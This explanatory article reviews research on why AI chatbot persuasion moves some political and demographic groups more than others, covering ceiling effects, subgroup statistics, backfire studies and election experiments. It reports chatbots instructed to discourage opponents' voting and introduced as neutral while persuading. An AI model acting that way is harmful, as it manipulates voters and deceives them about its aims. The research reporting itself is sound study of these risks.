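# Uneven persuasive effects of AI across political and demographic groups

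## How to tell whether persuasion is uneven

In experiments, a written conversation of about ten minutes with an AI chatbot can shift what people think about a policy or a candidate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that political campaigns already use AI to exchange texts with voters, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics.

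Researchers usually summarize a persuasion experiment with a single number, the persuasive effect. This is the average change in opinion that a message or conversation causes compared with a control group, usually measured in points on a scale from 0 to 100. An average of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that half the people moved 20 and the rest didn't move. Persuasion is uneven when one group moves farther than another, for example when Republicans move farther than Democrats, or people over 65 farther than people under 30. The persuasive effect within one such group is called a subgroup effect. A characteristic with which the size of the effect varies, such as age or party, is called a moderator.

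### The standard experiment

Most studies of chatbot persuasion follow roughly the same plan, as in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. A participant first reads a stance on British policy and rates it on three items, each from 0 to 100. The average of the three is the participant's starting opinion. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a persuasive or a neutral conversation. In the persuasive conversation, a chatbot is told to win the participant over to the stance, mainly by supplying information. Some participants talked with a human persuader instead. In the neutral conversation, which is the control, a chatbot discusses a nonpolitical topic. The persuasive chats could run from two to ten exchanges, and the median was six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rates the same stance again.

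Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, party and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the conversation or from chance. Comparing against the control chat removes changes that would have happened anyway, since people often answer a question a little differently the second time. If opinion rises from 45 to 58 after persuasive chats and from 45 to 47 after neutral ones, the persuasive effect is 11 points, not 13. Adjusting for the opening rating makes the estimate more precise by removing much of the variation between people. The opening rating also shows how much room each person had to move.

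Some studies have no neutral arm. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and compared the two groups with each other. They also report before-and-after changes, which are easier to read but can't separate the chatbot's effect from drift in opinion.

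*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, from a search that ended in May 2025. It found almost no difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations) between humans and large language models, the systems on which current chatbots run. That figure does not measure how either compares with no persuasion at all. It is also out of date, since the 2026 experiments found AI more persuasive than expert humans. Against a control group, the effects of AI are far from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports a set of experiments with 76,977 British adults, estimated effects of 8.6 to 11.8 points for four leading commercial models, and the 2026 experiments estimated 13.9. Effects on the choice between Harris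 and Trump were much smaller, around two or three points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) gives an average before-and-after shift of 8.4 points across one team's studies. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.5 to 16.3, because the shifts varied so much by issue and by study.

These effects on opinions were measured minutes after a chat. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their 2026 participants after five to ten months, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Opinions are also an unreliable proxy for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chats with AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points, but the conditions that changed attitudes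 most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. A moderator of opinion change may therefore not moderate behaviour.

### Four reasons why one group may move more

Suppose an experiment finds that one group moved 12 points and another moved 6. Several quite different things could lie behind the gap:

- **Susceptibility.** People in the group that moved 12 points may yield more to a given argument, whatever room they had to move.
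- **Room to move.** They may have started farther from the chatbot's position.
- **Arguments.** The chatbot may have had better arguments, or simply more of them, for the side that it put to them.
- **Exposure.** In ordinary life, though not in an experiment that gives everyone one chat, they may talk to persuasive chatbots more often.

When people say that a group is easy to persuade, they usually mean that it is susceptible. No experiment measures susceptibility directly, so researchers infer it from the difference between groups that remains after accounting for other explanations. Much published work only partly accounts for them.

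Persuasion can be uneven even if everyone is equally susceptible, because a chatbot may find more arguments for one side of an issue than for the other. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Ten more claims for one side would therefore suggest that the chatbot moves people about 3 points further toward that side than it moves others toward the opposite side. This is a rough estimate, since the 0.3 figure is a correlation across prompting strategies.

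Unlike a printed leaflet, a chatbot adapts, so two groups can receive different arguments from the same program. In the American election experiment, the researchers deliberately instructed the chatbot to encourage voting among people who already favoured its candidate and to discourage it among people who favoured the opponent. According to the journal's peer review file, which carries the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, they added a note that initial supporters and initial opponents thus received different treatments. Comparing the two groups therefore cannot separate the effect of the listener from the effect of the message. To isolate the listener's effect, a researcher has to hold the message fixed, for instance by giving both groups the same text.

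Across an electorate, how far a group shifts depends on how many of its members have persuasive chats with AI, as well as how strongly they respond. If a chat moves people in one group by 10 points but only 10 per cent of them ever have one, the group shifts by 1 point on average. If a chat moves people in another group by only 5 points but 40 per cent have one, that group shifts by 2 points, twice as far despite being less responsive. Experiments cannot measure these shares, so researchers have to observe how people use chatbots outside the laboratory.

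### Room to move and the ceiling effect

Differences in how far people's opinions can move are what researchers most easily mistake for differences in susceptibility. Suppose a chat closes a fifth of the distance between a person's current opinion and 100, the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 20 moves 16 points, while someone who starts at 70 moves only 6. Their raw changes differ by 10 points, even though both responded in the same proportion. If one party's voters mostly start near 20 and the other's near 70, party will appear to strongly moderate the effect.

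One remedy is to have the chatbot argue both sides, each to a random half of the participants. With the same rule, a fifth of the remaining distance, the pattern turns over:

| Starting opinion | Change when the chatbot argues for 100 | Change when it argues for 0 | Total distance over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | up 16 | down 4 | 20 |
| 70 | up 6 | down 14 | 20 |

The person at 20 looks persuadable in one direction and stubborn in the other. But each person's movements in the two directions add up to the same total, as they should for two equally susceptible people. Room to move is therefore a plausible explanation when a group moves farther only if the chatbot argues against its existing view, but a poor one when the group moves farther whichever side the chatbot takes.

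A ceiling effect is the extreme case, in which the measured change is small because people were already near the end of the scale. Lin and colleagues asked Americans how likely they were to vote, from 0 to 100, and the median answer was already 100. Among Trump supporters who began below 100, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the stated likelihood by 4.0 points relative to the pro-Harris one; among those who began at 100, the figure was 0.8. The corresponding figures for Harris supporters and the pro-Harris chatbot were 5.2 and 0.5. People who began at 100 could not give a higher number, so their small changes are not evidence that they resist encouragement to vote. The same problem affects the main outcome, the choice between the candidates. In the peer review file, Lin and colleagues agree that ceiling effects probably depress their estimates, since most people who already favoured the chatbot's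 candidate were at or very near the end of the scale, while all those who opposed that candidate were far from it.

A ceiling can also look like a backfire effect, in which people move away from the position argued for. In the Canadian part of the same research, supporters of Mark Carney who began below 100 became 5.4 points more likely to vote after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot, while those who began at exactly 100 became 1.2 points less likely. But a person at 100 can only stay or fall, so any carelessness in the second answer lowers the average. Both figures are before-and-after changes with no neutral chat for comparison, and the small decline was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

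There is no neutral way to adjust for how much room people have to move. The rule that a chat closes a fixed share of the distance is an assumption, and it is also reasonable to assume that equally susceptible people move the same number of points until they reach the end of the scale. If the person at 20 and the person at 70 both move 10 points, they are equally susceptible when measured in points. But the second person is far more susceptible when measured by share of the remaining distance, having closed a third of it while the first closed an eighth. A claim that one group is more susceptible than another is safest when it holds by both measures.

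Researchers can also compare people who gave the same opening answer, though this only partly solves the problem. Few staunch conservatives would give 70 to a left-wing proposal, and some of those who do have made a slip that they will correct at the second rating. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. They say that less room for change may account for part of the difference.

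### Why subgroup findings are fragile

Even a well-designed comparison of subgroups needs far more people than most experiments have. The statistician Andrew Gelman explained the arithmetic in a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. An "interaction" is a difference between subgroup effects. The calculation uses the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to be from the truth by chance.

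Suppose a study has N participants, half of whom have the persuasive chat, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 people, so its standard error is 2σ/√N. If the sample is also split equally into two groups, such as men and women, the difference between their effects involves four means, each from N/4 people. Its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. If this difference is also half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter of the ratio for the average effect. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, restoring the ratio takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people.

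Suppose the average effect is 10 points, with 12.5 among women and 7.5 among men, and the standard deviation (σ) is 20. An experiment needs about 125 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the average effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold. It needs about 2,000 to have the same chance of detecting the 5-point difference between women and men. With only 125, that chance is 10 per cent. Gelman shows by simulation that the studies that do find a significant difference overstate it, on average, more than threefold. Journals could then fill with reported differences of 15 points or more when the true difference is 5.

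The factor of 16 assumes equal groups and a difference between them half the size of the average effect. With subgroup effects of 15 and 5, the difference equals the average, and four times the sample is enough. Gelman's second post on the subject, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), gives a case in which the treatment works in one group and does nothing in the other. The difference is then twice the average effect, and estimating it takes the same sample as estimating the average. Persuasive effects rarely differ that much between groups. Unequal group sizes increase the sample needed. If people over 65 are a tenth of the sample, the same formula gives a factor of about 44 for a difference half the size of the average effect.

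The research-methods blog Data Colada suspects that so many papers report different effects across groups mainly because of two habits. Some researchers split the sample after the fact, at the median of one characteristic after another, until a result is significant at the 5 per cent level. Others find a statistically significant effect in one group but not in another, and treat this as a difference between the groups. The difference itself has to be tested. Suppose a chatbot moves Democrats 6 points and Republicans 4, each with a standard error of 2.5. The effect on Democrats is significant and the effect on Republicans is not, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is no evidence that the effects differ.

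Testing many characteristics raises the chance of a false positive. At the 5 per cent significance level, a characteristic that makes no difference to persuasion still has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to matter. If a study tests 14 unrelated characteristics and none of them matters, the chance that all 14 tests correctly show no difference is 0.95^14, or about 49 per cent. The study therefore has about a 51 per cent chance of finding at least one difference in persuadability between groups that does not exist.

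The crudest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 14 must pass at 0.36 per cent instead of 5. That guards well against any false positive but misses many real differences. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the findings. The researcher ranks the 14 p-values from smallest to largest (a p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the moderator made no difference). The smallest is compared with a threshold of 5 per cent times 1/14, the next with 5 per cent times 2/14, and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its own threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as findings. Hackenburg and colleagues applied this method to 14 characteristics in 2026, and two passed: initial attitude and prior knowledge of the issue. Both results concern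 AI's advantage over human persuaders, not the size of AI's own effect.

The peer review file for the election experiments shows that nearly all of the results survived a correction for multiple tests. When a referee first asked for the correction, the researchers replied that they had preregistered their main outcomes, meaning that they had filed them before collecting data, and that they doubted a correction was appropriate. In the next round, the referee objected that the supplement contained more than 40 outcome models and that the researchers treated many subgroup results as confirmed. The researchers then added the correction. A result that the referee had expected to fail held up, but a contrast between strong supporters and strong opponents of legalising psychedelics did not, and the researchers deleted their speculation about it. That analysis had included only 99 strong opponents.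 Such corrections cover only the tests that researchers report, so preregistering the choice of moderators matters as well.

### Causal forests

Testing one characteristic at a time has another weakness: the people who move most may be defined by a combination, such as older people who trust AI and care little about politics. Causal forests are a method for finding such combinations. Wager and Athey (2015), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, developed it from an older technique for prediction. The goal is the effect for people with a given set of characteristics x, which statisticians write as

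τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is a person's opinion after the persuasive chat, and Y(0) is the opinion the same person would have had after the neutral one. Each person has only one of the two chats, so the computer must estimate the difference by comparing similar people who had different chats.

*United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), an economics paper on the euro, describes the procedure in four steps. First, the computer draws a random sample of the data. Second, it splits the sample in two at the characteristic and cut-off that make the effects on the two sides differ most, such as age 52, then splits the resulting groups in the same way to form a tree. Third, in a step called honesty, it uses one part of the sample to choose the splits and a separate part to measure the effect within each final group. Fourth, it grows many trees on different samples and averages their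 estimates.

Honesty, which means using different participants to choose the splits and to estimate the effects, prevents a fluke from counting twice. A split at age 52 may look attractive only because a few older participants happened to change their views a lot, and using those same participants for the estimate would repeat the error. Wager and Athey proved that, under stated conditions, honest estimates centre on the true effect in large samples, which allows researchers to attach valid confidence intervals to them.

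Causal forests do not solve the problem of sample size, and they cannot explain the differences they find. A split on party may reflect differences in starting opinion, and those may matter because people already near the top of the scale have little room to move. The election researchers fitted causal forests at a referee's request, and a further round of review led them to label the results exploratory. Most such findings are exploratory until someone replicates them in new data.

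### Who is missing from online panels

All seven studies in the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues recruited through commercial services such as Prolific, Lucid and MTurk, where people sign up to answer surveys for money, and most participants were American. The 2026 experiments also used Prolific, paying English-speaking adults about £12 an hour, and many of them took part several times. Such panels leave out people who are offline, people who don't care to take surveys, and people who would quit if they learned they had to talk with a chatbot. The researchers behind the election experiments acknowledge in the peer review file that people who choose to take part in AI studies may show larger effects than those who do not.

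Random assignment makes the persuasive and neutral groups comparable with each other, but not with the public. Quotas can match a panel to the population on age and sex, but not on willingness to argue with an AI. The difference between panel members and the public is also probably larger in some groups than in others, which matters when studying uneven effects. A 25-year-old who answers online surveys may be fairly typical of 25-year-olds, but a 75-year-old who does so is likely to be more comfortable with computers than most people that age. An experiment could therefore find no difference between old and young because the panel lacked the older people who would have reacted differently.

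## Correction experiments and the backfire effect

Persuasion would be most uneven if the same message moved some people towards its conclusion and others away from it. Long before chatbots, researchers looked for such reversals by giving people evidence that contradicted their beliefs. Some early results suggested that a fact-check could leave the people who most needed it more misinformed. Larger experiments have since found almost no reversals, and the early studies had flaws that researchers could easily repeat when studying chatbots.

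### Mixed evidence on the death penalty

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 Stanford students, half of them in favour of capital punishment and half against. One study concluded that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students then rated how far their views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against. The same evidence had apparently made the two groups disagree more, a result known as attitude polarisation.

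Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern, with larger shifts of 2.6 and 3.1 points. They think the result is solid but has been misinterpreted. Everyone in the 1979 experiment read both studies, so there was no control group for measuring the evidence's effect. The students also estimated how much their own views had changed, and someone who has just spent an hour defending a position may well report holding it more firmly. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation in such reports, but according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarisation on average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that individuals do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but infrequently.

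In the 1979 experiment, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence when the students had seen only a summary of each study's result. The pro-deterrence result shifted supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4, and the anti-deterrence result shifted them by −0.7 and −0.9, respectively. The two sides diverged only after reading about the studies' methods, along with criticisms and rebuttals. Each side also judged the study that supported its view to be better conducted, a pattern called biased assimilation, which appeared again in the replication.

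### The Iraq weapons experiment

*When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) made the backfire effect famous. In autumn 2005, Nyhan and Reifler had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news report in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war and spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, read a version with a correction, which said that a CIA investigation had found no stockpiles of illicit weapons in Iraq at the time of the 2003 invasion. Among conservatives, 64 per cent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not read it. Among the other students, 13 per cent agreed with the correction present and 22 per cent without it.

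Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments in spring 2006, with 197 students. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also seemed to backfire: 67 per cent of conservatives who read it agreed with the claim, compared with 36 per cent of those who did not. A correction of a claim aimed at liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, had no detectable effect on liberals' beliefs. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment with a simpler article and question, the correction worked on conservatives. They then looked separately at students who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, and the correction failed among the eight conservatives in that group.

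### The failed replications

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested far more issues and people. They showed participants misleading statements by politicians of both parties, with or without a correction, and chose polarised subjects where backfire seemed most likely. An early version covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. Poynter (2016) reported that only the correction about Iraqi weapons backfired, and that a more simply worded version of it did not. The final version covered five experiments, 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and found no backfire.

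Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) quotes figures showing that corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85 per cent of issues among liberals, 96 per cent among moderates and 83 per cent among conservatives. These percentages count significant results, which depend on group size as well as on how much beliefs changed, so they are a poor measure of susceptibility. They do show that both liberals and conservatives usually accepted corrections.

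Nyhan and Reifler later joined Wood and Porter to test a correction of a false statement by Donald Trump about crime. The correction made people's beliefs more accurate whichever candidate they supported. Swire, Berinsky and colleagues also tested corrections of Trump's claims in *Processing political misinformation* (2017) and found no backfire in either of two experiments.

These studies dealt with facts. Guess and Coppock looked for the same reversal, which they call backlash, in opinions about policy as well. They gave some people evidence for a position and others evidence against it, and tested whether any group moved, on average, against the evidence it saw. Their first experiment, on gun control, used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans about ten days after the 2016 mass shooting in Orlando. The second showed people videos about the minimum wage, and the third gave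 them research reports on capital punishment modelled on the ones used in 1979. *Errata*, a later note on the paper, gives corrected counts of 1,169 participants for the second experiment and 686 for the third.

Guess and Coppock estimated 24 effects across people who started out in favour, opposed or in between. Twenty-three were in the direction of the evidence, 11 of them significantly, and the exception was smaller than its standard error. No party or ideological group showed backlash either. People who considered gun control unimportant appeared to become slightly more favourable to it after reading evidence against it, but that result was significant only at the 10 per cent level and did not survive correction for multiple tests. It is also the opposite of what theories of backlash predict, since they expect resistance from the people who care most.

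Some individuals can move the wrong way even when the average moves in the right direction. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this, and say their test could demonstrate backlash but never rule it out. They also used a statistical model to predict an effect for each participant, and reported that 93 per cent of the predicted effects of supportive evidence were positive. A rerun of the analysis with a current version of the software gave a figure between 97.7 and 99.6 per cent. But these predictions are based on characteristics like age and ideology, so they would miss anyone who backlashed for more personal reasons.

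Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) reviewed the research in *Searching for the Backfire Effect* and concluded that backfire is not a robust phenomenon and may be a product of measurement error. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, calls the effect extremely rare in practice and says that journalists and other researchers read far more into the 2010 paper he co-wrote than its results supported. Only two of that paper's five experiments produced backfire, counting one that it mentions in a footnote.

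### How noise and wording can look like backfire

The subgroups were too small to give precise estimates. The first Iraq experiment included only 33 conservatives, so a difference of 32 percentage points has a margin of error of about 32 points. Nyhan and Reifler's main analysis was more sensitive because it used all 130 students and a five-point scale of agreement. It found a significant backfire among conservatives, but that result still rested on a few dozen people at one university. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that later reports of backfire came from different subgroups: Republicans in one study, Republicans with a strong interest in politics in another, and politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin in a third. A real mechanism should produce backfire in the same kind of person across studies.

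The question's wording probably contributed too. In 2005 the students had to say whether Iraq had possessed weapons that Saddam "was able to hide or destroy" just before American forces arrived. A conservative could accept that nobody had found any weapons and still agree, since hiding or destroying them would explain why. The correction also mentioned Saddam's decision in the 1990s to destroy known stockpiles of chemical weapons, which a hasty reader might take as confirmation. In 2006 the question no longer mentioned hiding or destroying weapons, and the backfire disappeared. Nyhan and Reifler list the wording as one possible reason, along with the war becoming less important to conservatives.

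A third problem is the use of a single question to measure a belief. Answers to one question are noisy, and noise produces regression to the mean: people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a less extreme one the second time, whatever happens in between. Suppose that the average belief in a false claim is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and that the spread of answers is the same on both occasions. If the correlation between the two answers is r, someone who first answers 10 will on average answer

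50 + r × (10 − 50)

the second time. With a reliable question (r = 0.85) that is 16, and with an unreliable one (r = 0.40) it is 34. Now add a correction that lowers everyone's belief by 10 points. On the reliable question the person goes from 10 to 6. On the unreliable one the same person goes from 10 to 24, and looks like a case of backfire even though the correction worked.

In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 81 per cent of reported backfire effects came from single questions. Single-question measures showed backfire 37 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for measures that combined several questions. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested whether unreliable measurement could explain the effect. In two experiments, with 388 and 532 people,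 participants rated 21 false claims and rated them again three weeks later. Only some had seen corrections. No claim backfired more often with a correction than without one. The claims that most often appeared to backfire were those people answered least consistently, with correlations between backfire and reliability of −0.61 and −0.73. It made no difference how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it.

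Regression to the mean cannot explain the Iraq result, because Nyhan and Reifler measured beliefs only once and compared randomly assigned groups. It could seriously distort the results of chatbot studies that report only before-and-after changes, especially among people who began with extreme opinions.

Researchers also once feared that corrections would backfire because repeating a myth makes it more familiar. Repetition alone does make claims seem truer. But Swire-Thompson and colleagues found little or no evidence that belief increases when a clear correction accompanies the myth. They cite a meta-analysis of ten studies that found no significant difference between corrections that repeat the myth and those that don't. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) describes a failed attempt to reproduce one of the best-known examples, using several questions for each outcome instead of one.

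### Motivated reasoning and Bayesian updating

The theory behind backfire is motivated reasoning, the idea that people process evidence in a way that protects conclusions they want to keep. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that contradict their beliefs, try harder to refute them, and judge them weaker. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that this could lead to backfire because someone who argues hard enough against an unwelcome correction may finish with more arguments for their original belief than they had before, and so become more convinced of it.

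The main rival is Bayesian updating, in which people revise their beliefs according to how well each piece of evidence fits the possibilities. If a fact-checker declares a claim false, the rule is

odds after = odds before × P(declared false, if the claim is true) ÷ P(declared false, if the claim is false)

The odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose one reader thinks the fact-checker would declare the claim false 90 per cent of the time if it is false and, by mistake, 30 per cent of the time if it is true. If the fact-checker declares it false, this reader should divide the odds by three. A second reader thinks the fact-checker would declare this claim false 90 per cent of the time whether or not it is true. A third thinks the fact-checker is deceptive and would declare the claim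 false 60 per cent of the time if it is true but only 30 per cent of the time if it is false.

| Belief before | After, if the fact-checker seems accurate | After, if it seems to reject the claim regardless | After, if it seems deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 95% | 97% |
| 80% | 57% | 80% | 89% |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | 33% |

All of these people have applied the rule correctly. Among those who trust the fact-checker, the person who started at 80 per cent moves 23 percentage points and the person who started at 95 per cent moves only 9, although both gave the evidence the same weight. People who expected the fact-checker to reject the claim whether or not it was true learn nothing from the rejection. People who think the fact-checker is deceptive become more confident in the claim, which researchers would count as backfire in an experiment. If one party's voters trust a source more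 than the other party's voters do, the source should change their beliefs more, and that difference alone is not evidence that either side reasons badly.

Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that mixed evidence can also polarise people who evaluate it without bias. For example, one person reading about the death penalty may have learned to trust comparisons between neighbouring states, while another trusts comparisons before and after a change in the law. If two new studies use these two methods and reach opposite conclusions, each person will reasonably give more weight to the study that uses the method they trust. If the methods also shaped their original opinions, they may end up further apart.

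This makes the two theories hard to tell apart. Guess and Coppock note that each is compatible with either backlash or its absence. The failed replications do limit how powerful motivated reasoning can be, since any counter-arguing people do seldom reverses the effect of a correction. To show that a group is reasoning badly, researchers would have to measure its beliefs and its trust in the source beforehand, then show that its beliefs changed less than these measurements imply. Even then, they could not use Bayes' rule to determine whether the group's distrust was justified.

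### Parallel persuasion

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues from a large collection of survey experiments that people on opposite sides generally respond to the same information in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both sides can therefore be persuaded without coming any closer to agreement. If information moves one group from 30 to 35 and another from 70 to 75, they are still 40 points apart. Nyhan likewise reports that factual information often changes opinions in parallel across parties. On this account, polarised opinion is not evidence that people ignore facts, because they may have started with different views or heard different information since.

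Coppock's earlier experiments with Guess support the claim about direction better than the claim about amount. The table gives their estimates of how far people moved after seeing one-sided evidence, compared with people who saw evidence on both sides. The capital punishment figures show the effect of seeing two reports on the same side.

| Outcome | Initial view | Evidence in favour | Evidence against | Total distance |
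|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred minimum wage | opponents | up $0.60 | down $0.70 | $1.30 |
| | supporters | up $1.40 | down $1.70 | $3.10 |
| Support for raising it (1 to 7) | opponents | up 0.77 | down 0.13 | 0.90 |
| | supporters | up 0.35 | down 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Belief that the death penalty deters crime (1 to 7) | opponents | up 0.62 | down 0.40 | 1.02 |
| | supporters | up 0.24 | down 0.72 | 0.96 |
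| Support for the death penalty (1 to 7) | opponents | up 0.15 | down 0.08 | 0.23 |
| | supporters | up 0.03 | down 0.65 | 0.68 |

On support for raising the minimum wage, opponents moved further up and supporters moved further down, but the total distances were nearly equal. This is what we would expect if the two groups were equally persuadable but had different amounts of room to move. When asked what the minimum wage should be in dollars, the same supporters moved more than twice as far as the same opponents. Whether the two groups are equally persuadable therefore depends on the question asked. Several of the individual estimates are imprecise, and small differences in the table mean little.

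In the death penalty results, both sides' beliefs about deterrence shifted by about one point in total, but supporters' attitudes moved three times as far as opponents'. Perhaps many opponents object to executions for moral reasons unrelated to deterrence, so they could accept the evidence completely and still have no reason to change their position.

### The resistance that remains

A correction can change a factual belief without changing the related opinion. According to Nyhan, this can happen when people accept an unwelcome fact but interpret it to suit their side, for instance by blaming someone else for it. The evidence on how often opinions follow facts is mixed. The question matters for chatbots that persuade mainly by supplying information, since two groups may learn the same things from a chat but care about them to different degrees.

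Corrections also seldom remove all the influence of a false claim. In an experiment described in *Does truth matter to voters?* (2018), people read that the police suspected Aboriginal Australians of robbing a liquor store, and then that the police no longer did. Some readers still explained later details of the story by saying that the robbers spoke an Aboriginal language, although most remembered the retraction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and it is often strongest when the false claim suits a person's politics. *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) reports that corrections had a moderate average effect, 0.39 standard deviations, in one meta-analysis of science misinformation. Nyhan notes that corrections tend to work less well on real-world politics.

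The effect of a correction fades. When Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level. Politicians and partisan media keep repeating false claims, while corrections reach few of the people who need them. Nyhan cites a study from the weeks before the 2016 election in which only 3 per cent of the people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. A false belief can therefore last for years in a group whose members would accept a correction if they saw one.

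Real reversals occasionally happen, especially when a message seems to tell people what to do. This can provoke psychological reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom, sometimes by doing the opposite. *Evaluating source credibility effects in health labelling using vending machines* reports that a health label meant to reduce purchases in a hospital increased them, and suggests reactance as one explanation. But the increase appeared only in credit card sales at the emergency department's machine, so the result has the same weakness as the early backfire findings. Training people to spot manipulation can also have unwanted effects, though mostly small ones. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) found that short videos generally helped, but some viewers became less confident in their ability to detect manipulation or more willing to share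 certain manipulative posts.

### Corrections delivered by AI

The correction in the Iraq experiment was a single paragraph, so it could not answer objections that conservatives may have thought of, whereas a chatbot can respond to objections as people raise them. If people resist corrections by counter-arguing, these conversations are a new way to test how much they still resist when each argument gets a response.

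*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether conversations with an AI could weaken the beliefs of 2,190 Americans who believed in conspiracy theories. Each participant described a theory and the evidence they found convincing, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about something unrelated. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent on average, which is 16 points for someone who began at 80, and the reduction was still there two months later.

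It also held among participants whose beliefs were deeply entrenched and important to their identity, for whom the theory of backfire would predict a reversal. A ceiling effect could hide backfire among people who began at 100, but it could not make the average fall. Because the control group began with similar beliefs, regression to the mean cannot explain the difference between the groups.

In *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (2024), Mitchell Linegar and colleagues tested prebunks, which are corrections given before a false claim. Their August 2024 experiment, with 4,293 registered American voters, used short texts written with the help of a language model. The texts warned of common election fraud myths and explained why they were wrong. They reduced belief in the myths for at least a week and increased confidence in election integrity. The effects were consistent across party lines, although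 Republicans had heard many of these myths from their own party's leaders.

Neither experiment reported a group that moved towards the false claims on average. However, both used AI to argue for accurate conclusions, and the AI had the better arguments. When a chatbot argues for a candidate or policy, the facts may not favour one side as clearly, and voters of different parties may have better reasons to respond differently.

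## Chatbot experiments compared by party

Elections are useful for studying party differences because a chatbot can campaign for either side and researchers can randomly assign which side each voter hears. Lin and colleagues did this before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and they also tested arguments about a Massachusetts ballot measure. Two other projects tested arguments about policy. Several results suggest that people on the right change their opinions more, but the pattern varies with the issue, the model and how opinion is measured.

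### Who moved in the American election

Participants first placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump). Each chose the policy issue or the personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them and wrote about why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted one of the two candidates and could search the web. People who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris one. The gap was about 3.8 points in conversations about policy and about 2 points in those about personality. Feelings towards the two parties did not change.

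Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the paper's supplement, however, the researchers introduced the chatbot to American participants as neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its instructions at the end. Voters therefore had less reason to discount its arguments than those of a party canvasser.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that the chatbots were better at persuading people who initially opposed their candidate than at mobilising existing supporters. News reports disagree about which party's voters moved more. The Star's *Studies* (2025) and Smithsonian magazine report that Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards the other candidate and Harris supporters a little over 2, while Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* gives the larger figure for Harris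 supporters.

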